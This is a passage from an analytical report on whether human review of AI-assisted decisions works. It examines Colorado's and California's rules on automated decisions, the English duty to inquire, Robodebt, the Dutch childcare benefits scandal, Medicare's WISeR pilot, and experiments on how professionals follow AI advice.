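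To rebut the presumption, a deployer needs evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output. The deployer also needs evidence that this person had as much time as the work reasonably required, the authority to carry out their own review, and expertise in the subject.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores, but he can probably rebut it if he has evidence of his review. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate can't rebut it. By analogy, a benefits caseworker who checks the payslips, phones the employer and also sees a risk score could use her notes of the call to rebut the presumption. A colleague who refuses everyone scoring above 80 without opening their files would have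 no evidence of a review.

A deployer can also cite decisions that went against the AI's output as evidence of real review, but this evidence is easy to misread. If a system is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer of 200 cases will find about two that need an override, so a low count doesn't prove that she is careless. An office could also override a few recommendations for no good reason, just to look independent. Notes of what the reviewer read and whom she called are better evidence, because they show how she decided even when she agreed with the AI.

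If the rebuttal succeeds, the act does not cover the tool's use in that decision. As in Europe, the claimant then loses the right to a review on request, so the claimant's protection depends heavily on how strictly the attorney general and the courts examine the evidence.

### Asking for a review in Colorado

If the AI influenced an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision, the AI's part in it and the person's rights. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft of the rules from the Colorado Department of Law, shows how specific the explanation should be. Telling someone she failed to meet "internal standards" would not be enough. A landlord who set a higher deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, 82 out of 100 in the example, and the data behind it. A deployer that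 couldn't explain how its AI influenced the decision would be in breach.

Under the draft, the deployer would also have to tell the person what information was missing, but it would not have to accept anything new until she asked for a human review. A claimant whose payslip had been lost would therefore have to request a review just to get the payslip considered.

According to Staney, the adopted rules give the deployer 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the person asks for a human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. A woman refused on 1 March, for example, might not get the explanation until 31 March. If she asked for a review that day, the answer might not come until 15 May, when she could be two and a half months behind on the rent.

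The statute requires the deployer to assign this review to someone with the training to do it and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, must not "default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits and the main factors that produced it. The requirement to consider primary evidence is probably the most valuable part of the definition for someone like Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whom a background check wrongly flagged. Her reviewer would have to look at the underlying record and could not just confirm that the program had flagged it.

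Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. This protects the claimant from a reviewer who reads only an AI-written summary of the file, but it also prevents the reviewer from getting help from a second program. The ban seems a reasonable trade-off when someone has requested a human review, but it would be hard to justify for every decision an agency makes.

However, deployers owe a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might say that reviewing a refused £200 loan costs more than the loan would earn. The phrase makes even less sense for a public benefit, which is not a commercial product. The act also gives the claimant a right to have inaccurate facts corrected, but not a score or a prediction.

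### Whether anyone can enforce it yet

The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. On 3 December 2026, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final, and said a court order had put enforcement on hold.

The order came out of a lawsuit over the 2024 law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. Staney reports that the block will last until two weeks after the judge rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) also describes enforcement as suspended. But KPA, a workplace compliance company, thinks the new act has removed the lawsuit's immediate practical effect. Both readings are understandable, because the judge issued the order against the 2024 text and the legislature has since rewritten that part of the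 state code. Until the court clears this up, it is uncertain whether enforcement will start in January.

Enforcement may be light even after that. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives individuals no new right to sue, though they keep their existing rights under discrimination law. Until 2030, he must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action, unless the violation can't be fixed or was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need the equivalent of two-fifths of one extra employee.

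### What business and campaigners wanted

The technology industry's main complaint was that the act covers too much. CCIA (2026), a trade association, told the attorney general that the act's threshold was significantly lower than California's. It asked him to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, have a higher threshold than Colorado's (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only when a business uses an AI output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, the business generally has to let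 people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rules don't cover smaller businesses, and their list of subjects includes neither insurance nor public benefits.

California's Senate Bill 947 (2026), as introduced, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A person would have to check the system's output against other evidence.

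CCIA's proposal would make Colorado's law far easier to avoid, because authority is the easiest part of a review to provide. Nevada's referees have full authority over unemployment appeals, but that does little to protect a claimant if the referee spends only five minutes on the appeal. California's test requires the reviewer to do some analysis, and Colorado's rules also require that she had time to do it.

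The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the presumption itself in Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and urged the attorney general to narrow it to the statute's standard. The objection has some merit, because the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, and a manager may see a score that has no effect. But the Colorado General Assembly expressly allowed the attorney general to create presumptions about material influence, and deployers can rebut this one. Deployers also know far more than a rejected applicant about how they reached the decision, so it makes sense for them to supply the evidence.

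The August draft also called for an independent reviewer where feasible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted reviewers to be judged on competence and authority instead, with no requirement for organisational separation, and thought existing business records should be enough to document a review. The statute supports SIFMA on separation, since it requires only that the deployer designate a reviewer. Still, someone reviewing a close colleague's refusal has reasons to uphold it.

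Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made the better argument about records. In a comment to the attorney general, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill argued that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it, and proposed that deployers record what their reviewers considered. Ordinary business records may show when a review took place without showing whether the reviewer looked at evidence such as a payslip.

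SIFMA also argued that the draft's provisions for a stay, or pause, went beyond the attorney general's powers. A stay could keep a claimant's payments going while she waits for the reviewer.

Businesses' strongest argument was that they had too little time to prepare. AFSA (2026), an association of lenders, warned in September that its members might have two months or less to build a review process with trained staff and proper records. The rules were adopted six weeks before the act takes effect. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, and SIFMA asked for enforcement to begin in January 2028. The attorney general's department replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind the department. But deployers have known since May that reviewers would need training, authority and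 access to the evidence, because those requirements are in the act.

By contrast, the privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Business groups at the same hearing complained about conflicts with existing laws as well as the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The adopted rules partly satisfied both sides. They kept the presumption and the ban on AI assistance, which suited campaigners, but deployers can still escape the act by documenting a proper review.

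### When the AI only advises

An older doctrine in English law may reach further than any of these statutes. In a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over school reorganisation, Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, or the duty to inquire, and it applies to public bodies generally.

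On this argument, the duty to make reasonable inquiries belongs to whoever takes the decision, whether the information came from a colleague, a consultant or an AI program. An official who adopts a program's recommendation has still taken a decision and must have made those inquiries first. If the program reports that a claimant has no payslips, but her letter in the file says she posted them last week, a reasonable official would look for them. The agency might also have to find out how often the program makes this mistake. Nobody has to show that the decision was solely automated, or that the score influenced it more than trivially.

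A 2020 case about facial recognition gives this some support. South Wales Police used software to look for wanted people in crowds, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal still held that the force should have investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court relied on a statutory equality duty, so the case doesn't settle how far Tameside goes. But it shows that a public body may still have to examine the system even when a person checks each result.

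The Tameside duty of inquiry is weaker in practice than it sounds. In a 2014 case over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that the public body decides how much inquiry to make, and judges step in only if its choice was irrational. An agency that had tested its software thoroughly could reasonably rely on it more, so the duty requires less checking of individual cases as systems improve. The duty doesn't bind private lenders or employers. A claimant must normally seek judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. Someone challenging a single mistaken refusal would usually do better to appeal to a tribunal, which can look at the facts again. Tameside is more useful to a charity that wants to show an agency never asked whether its software worked.

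### The laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Test of a real review | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A program alone takes a significant decision; a score can count if others draw strongly on it | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies, and provide safeguards | The reviewer has authority and competence, and actually affects results | Data protection authorities can fine; individuals can sue |
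| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Inform the person; allow representations, human intervention and a challenge | ICO draft: a trained person with power to change the outcome considers every case before it takes effect | The ICO can fine; individuals can sue |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system serves a listed purpose, such as deciding on benefits | Design the system for oversight and assign competent people to it | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system; no test for each case | National authorities, from 2 December 2027 |
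| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a federal decision with significant effects | Test, monitor and oversee the system; offer human review where practicable | Trained staff and suitable oversight; no detailed test for each case | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | AI output materially influences a decision; the rules presume this if the deployer reviewed a score | Explain the decision, correct data and offer human review where commercially reasonable | To rebut the presumption: independent analysis, time, authority and expertise. On request: a trained reviewer, primary evidence and no AI help | Attorney general only; reportedly on hold |
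| California privacy rules | A business makes a significant decision without human involvement | Give notice and access, and generally an opt-out or a human appeal | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| English duty to inquire | A public body takes a decision, with or without AI | Take reasonable steps to get the relevant information | The extent of the inquiry was rational | Judicial review |

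## How has human review failed in practice?

The legal tests for a real review mostly concern whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to disagree. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show what can happen to claimants when officials lack these things, and public inquiries have established most of the facts in both. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in January 2026, requires a clinician to review every refusal. The pilot's delays are well documented, but the more serious allegation, that the clinicians' reviews are not real, remains unproven.

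### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, asks claimants to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on that fortnight's income. The tax office gets its earnings figures from employers, usually as a total for the year. Centrelink's software compared the two records and picked out people whose yearly total was higher than the earnings they had reported.

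Until then, a compliance officer looked into such mismatches and could ask the employer for payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, described how the scheme shifted this work to claimants. A letter told them to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find the payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

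Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her income evenly across the year, at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the software counts A$13,000 as undeclared income for that period.

The method was also unlawful, because the legislation based benefits on what people earned each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that income averaging didn't fit the law. The commission found that the proposal still went to cabinet without mentioning a need to change the legislation.

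Removing the officers allowed Centrelink to increase these interventions from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Some staff could see that the debts were wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her managers and then the head of her department that Centrelink was demanding money people didn't owe, but she had no power to stop the letters.

Appeals didn't stop them either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants couldn't cite Carney's reasoning. An appeal by the department might have led to a public ruling against the whole scheme.

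The scheme became a public controversy around Christmas 2016, when claimants began sharing their letters online and journalists reported their stories. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and criticised the scheme's fairness, but did not settle whether it was lawful. The commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, Centrelink recalculated it as zero, which made a ruling unnecessary. In November 2019, the government conceded a case brought by another claimant, Deanna Amato.

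By then the Robodebt scheme had wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021. The government agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told it about sons who had taken their own lives while facing the scheme's demands.

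Having an officer review each Robodebt case would have helped only if the officer had been free to investigate it. Centrelink staff had sometimes averaged income by hand before the scheme, and an officer instructed to do so would have reached the same wrong debt more slowly. Claimants needed an officer who could phone the employer and a senior official who would act on the lawyers' warning.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

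The Netherlands pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance. It bases the payments on parents' own estimates of their income and hours and adjusts the amount later, so small mistakes are common. After a highly publicised benefit fraud in 2013, Dutch politicians demanded much stricter controls.

From that year until 2019, the tax administration's benefits office used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They couldn't tell whether the cause was an unusual number of childcare hours or something irrelevant, so they could only search the file for anything wrong. In a file full of contracts and invoices, they would often find something, such as a missing signature,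 which would then seem to confirm the flag.

One hidden factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Officials might have objected to this factor if they had known about it.

Officials also had little power to make a repayment demand proportionate, even when they could see that a family's mistake was trivial. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill. If a family could not prove that it had paid a few hundred euros of its share, the office reclaimed the benefit for the entire year, which could mean tens of thousands of euros over several years. Officials believed that the law left them no choice, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, upheld that reading until October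 2019.

A parliamentary committee's report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. It mainly criticised the all-or-nothing rule and the office's group investigations, in which a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to its customers. In 2014, for example, the team stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. People ran those investigations, so the algorithm was only partly responsible for the scandal. It brought more families under suspicion, but human decisions and the all-or-nothing rule ruined many who had never had a high score.

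The Dutch authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. It is less certain whether the scandal also led to more children being taken into care, a harm often linked to it. The national statistics office counted more than 1,600 children from affected families whom the authorities placed in care between 2015 and 2021. But when it compared these families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more common.

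The facts took years to come out. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began fighting the Eindhoven cases in 2014, and the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of those families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, advised in a memo that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate the families. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story with two members of parliament. Parents who asked to see their own files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. The government resigned in January 2021.

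### WISeR's clinicians and how the contractors earn money

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Patients in Original Medicare, the part the government runs directly, have rarely needed permission before treatment. WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, changed this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, and could affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

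The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, hired one technology company for each state. A doctor sends the company a patient's records, and the company uses AI to help check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a goal of automatic approval wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This selective review is sensible in principle, because it assigns people to the decisions most likely to leave a patient without care.

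The government also has good reasons to check these services. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, prompting a federal inspector general to warn of fraud. An unnecessary operation can cause pain or infection, so a correct refusal may protect the patient as well as the taxpayer.

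The controversy is mostly about how the contractor is paid. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, it earns a share of what Medicare would have spent each time a refusal stands. *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026) reports that the American Heart Association put the share at 10–20%. The contractor earns nothing for an approval, and it loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets it approved or the patient wins on appeal.

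This last rule, which CMS presents as a safeguard, only partly removes the incentive to refuse care wrongly. Suppose an injection would have cost Medicare $1,000 and, for simplicity, that the contractor's share is 15%. The contractor earns $150 if its refusal stands. If someone overturns a wrongful refusal, it earns nothing, the same as if it had approved the injection. If half the patients it wrongly refuses give up, it earns an average of $75 per wrongful refusal, before costs.

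Those costs matter, and CMS has tried to add to them. The contractor pays for handling every resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits the contractor's decisions and reduces its pay if they are inaccurate or late. But *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that, according to CMS's data guide, a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a contractor from the program, which is a more serious deterrent.

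None of this proves that any clinician refused a patient for money. The incentive applies to the company, and the clinician who signs may never feel it, but the company controls the software and the review process the clinician uses.

Under WISeR, Medicare's regular claims contractors still formally pay or deny each bill. But in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that these contractors must follow the WISeR company's determination, so the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. An employee of a regular contractor who thinks a refusal is wrong therefore can't overrule it by paying the bill. The regular contractors also have less reason than the WISeR companies to refuse payment, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

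The GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance and did not change the coverage rules. The GAO's ruling was about procedure, and critics sometimes overstate it. The GAO found that the new arrangements could affect who gets paid, but did not find that they had led to wrongful refusals. It noted the requirement for clinicians and described the program's ultimate effects as unclear.

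### Refusals, delays and warning letters

Much of the evidence about WISeR is public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September.

Published counts of the refusals conflict. Cohen, writing for EFF, reports that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo, also citing the released records, reports 5,944 refusals by two contractors over the same period. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

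A high refusal rate doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, since CMS chose these services because it believed doctors were overusing them. The rise in Texas is also ambiguous, because some doctors may have sent in a missing scan and some reviewers may have corrected their own mistakes. Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, reports a much more favorable figure, an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases, but that counts only cases in which the clinical data supported approval. To know how many refusals were wrong, someone independent would have to re-examine a random sample of the files.

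The delays are better documented. Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but CMS's internal reports describe many late answers, including a request that waited 83 days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, gives figures from Washington State. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell opposes WISeR and the hospitals dislike the extra work, but CMS's own records also show long delays.

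One patient in the report, a 78-year-old retired mailman called Michael Edgerly, needed an injection for severe back pain. The contractor refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime, he could not drive or leave the house. He offered to pay for it himself, but was turned down while his doctor's office contested the refusal.

The safeguard has a gap because a clinician has to review and sign a refusal but not a delay. A patient whose request sits in a queue for six weeks goes without treatment in that time, just like one who was refused.

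CMS did notice the problems. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* quotes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It criticised Innovaccer, in Ohio, for failing to open its online portal even after an extension, and threatened to withhold payment. It told Virtix that some of the company's decision letters had been blank or unfinished, and that its "denial patterns" cast doubt on its compliance with the program's rules.

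Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical faults and a late start, and insisted that its clinical reviews had been unaffected. Virtix attributed its early delays to receiving more requests than it expected, according to The Spokesman-Review. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that the order concerned timeliness, not the accuracy of the company's AI. Hanson also cautions that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

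Ohio had a different problem. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. That wouldn't hurt patients, but it meant nobody would be checking for the waste that WISeR was supposed to prevent.

The most important open question is whether clinicians really review the refusals. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told Howie that some doctors doubt it, because they can't believe a trained physician would have made some of these decisions. Tahir gives two examples. An Arizona doctor asked for an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness.

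Doctors suspect that AI invented these details and that nobody checked. Their suspicion is reasonable, but an overworked clinician could also have misread the file. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any such AI errors. CMS could help settle this by publishing how long its contractors' clinicians spend on each refusal and how often they overrule the software.

Congress has not stopped the program. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding, but that bill stalled.

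### When agreeing is the easiest thing to do

The insurer Cigna's handling of claims shows that doctors can sign off on decisions with little review. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna program called PxDx, which compared each patient's test with their diagnosis and flagged claims where Cigna's rules did not cover that test for that diagnosis. Company doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

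Nobody can open a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputed the story and described PxDx as a simple way to match billing codes for common, low-cost tests. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That is a fair point about the harm, though patients could still be left with the bill. If the rules can settle such claims without medical judgment, Cigna could say so and let the software refuse them. If the claims do need judgment, the doctors didn't have time for it. Either way, the doctor's signature misled patients about how their claims had been reviewed.

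Time pressure can lead reviewers to approve whatever the software recommends, even if no one has told them to agree or offered them a bonus for refusing people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official must finish 200 cases in an eight-hour day. Agreeing with the software takes her one minute, but an override takes 20, because she has to read the file and write down her reasons. She has time for at most 14 overrides, or 7% of her cases. If the software is wrong in 10% of them, she can't correct all 20 mistakes, however conscientious she is.

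In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, over its use of a program called nH Predict. The insurer's subsidiary naviHealth used the program to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors had recommended, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. If this is true, employees could override the program only at some risk to their jobs.

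The families also claim that the program had a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to refusals that nobody contested. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and says it only helps to plan care while physicians apply Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the court could examine whether they had done so. The ruling allowed the families to seek evidence for their allegations but did not find that the allegations were true.

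### Refusals that nobody contests

Few people appeal, which limits how well appeals can expose a bad review process. Howie reports that in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, 82% of people don't appeal a refusal, although more than 75% of appealed refusals are overturned. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal PxDx refusals. A company that expects so few appeals can predict that most of its mistaken refusals will cost it nothing.

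Under WISeR, a patient can't formally appeal against an advance refusal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), she can appeal only after the provider has performed the service, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. She therefore needs a doctor who is willing to treat her and risk not being paid, which few would do for an expensive implant.

Resubmitting the request is easier than appealing. Doctors can do it as often as they like and can ask to discuss the case with another clinician. If the request then succeeds, the contractor loses its payment. For most patients this is a much more useful protection than an appeal. But it works only if the doctor's office has the staff to keep trying, and hospitals in Washington have already had to hire more people for the paperwork.

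Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal show that appeals can also fail when people do use them. Centrelink lost Robodebt cases before tribunal member Terry Carney but continued the scheme. The people affected needed a tribunal that could order a change to the whole scheme. Dutch parents lost their appeals before judges who shared the benefits office's reading of the law, and they needed judges who were prepared to question the rule itself.

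### The moral crumple zone

When a supervised system goes wrong, people tend to blame whoever was supervising it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it.

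One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, suddenly in control in a confusing situation, stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when the plane was especially hard to fly. Accounts that blame only pilot error leave out the role of the people who designed the system to work this way.

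A WISeR clinician could end up in the same position. CMS emphasises that a licensed clinician, not a machine, recommends every refusal. If a refusal proves indefensible, the clinician's professional judgment will be the obvious thing to question, even if the company gave her a misleading summary and too little time to read the file. There is no public evidence that this has happened yet, but the risk exists whenever a program requires a signature without controlling the conditions in which people sign.

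Junior staff did not take most of the blame in either of the two completed scandals. In 2024 an Australian government inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of departments, had breached the public service's code of conduct over Robodebt. In the Netherlands the whole cabinet resigned. But placing responsibility that high took years of lawsuits, journalism and public inquiries.

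Until then, both governments mostly blamed the claimants. Elish's idea concerns operators, but it also describes Robodebt's claimants well. Once Centrelink had removed its own officers, only the claimant was left to check the calculation. She often had no payslips and no clear explanation of how the software had calculated the debt. If she failed to correct it, Centrelink could add a 10% penalty.

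## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim, and Dutch benefits officials didn't know why an application had scored highly. Reviewers with more time, better information and real authority might catch more of the AI's mistakes, but Green doubts they would do so reliably.

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court decisions about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people being able to tell good advice from bad, but Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests they can't. For example, police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

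Green also thinks some of these policies contradict themselves. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge.

He criticizes case review and would rather have institutions control the whole system. Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public guessed at outcomes such as reoffending. Professionals deciding real cases might do better, and he mentions one office where they did.

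The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This is hard to measure because a researcher needs to know both the right answer and what would have happened without the reviewer.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to show how well they worked. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and showed how trustworthy they were by deciding how much to send back to the lender.

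The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, deciding which one to hire or lend to. They earned more money if they chose well. About a third had no AI. The rest saw overall grades and grades for each characteristic from either the fair or the generic AI, and the researchers told them which AI it was. Participants with the generic AI therefore knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

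EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as others followed a fair one, and suggests that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. But neither group followed the AI much. Even when it graded one applicant far above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes the finding less striking, since people who largely ignore both versions will follow them about equally.

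The scores in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), show that ignoring the AI cost the participants money.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenders: points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lenders: points repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
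| Employers: sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Employers: sums solved if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI advice, the professionals did no better than random selection, and the advice didn't improve their choices. The AI's lead may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

The AI did affect discrimination. Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, and the generic AI made the bias against Italians worse. The two publications differ on how the generic AI affected the treatment of women. The conference paper describes a preference for women turning into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the full report show a weaker effect, with the preference shrinking overall and turning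 into a bias against women among male participants.

The researchers worried that prejudiced people might use even a fair AI's advice to discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI, which also means the AI didn't restrain those preferences.

Thirteen volunteers later took part in interviews and small workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities, though the experiment provided little support for this. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

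The experiment is a limited test of human review because the generic AI had all six facts that the professionals knew about each applicant. The professionals couldn't phone a previous employer or ask for a missing document, which is how a benefits official might discover that the software is wrong. The stakes were also low, as participants earned about €4 to €6 on average.

### Following, ignoring and forgetting

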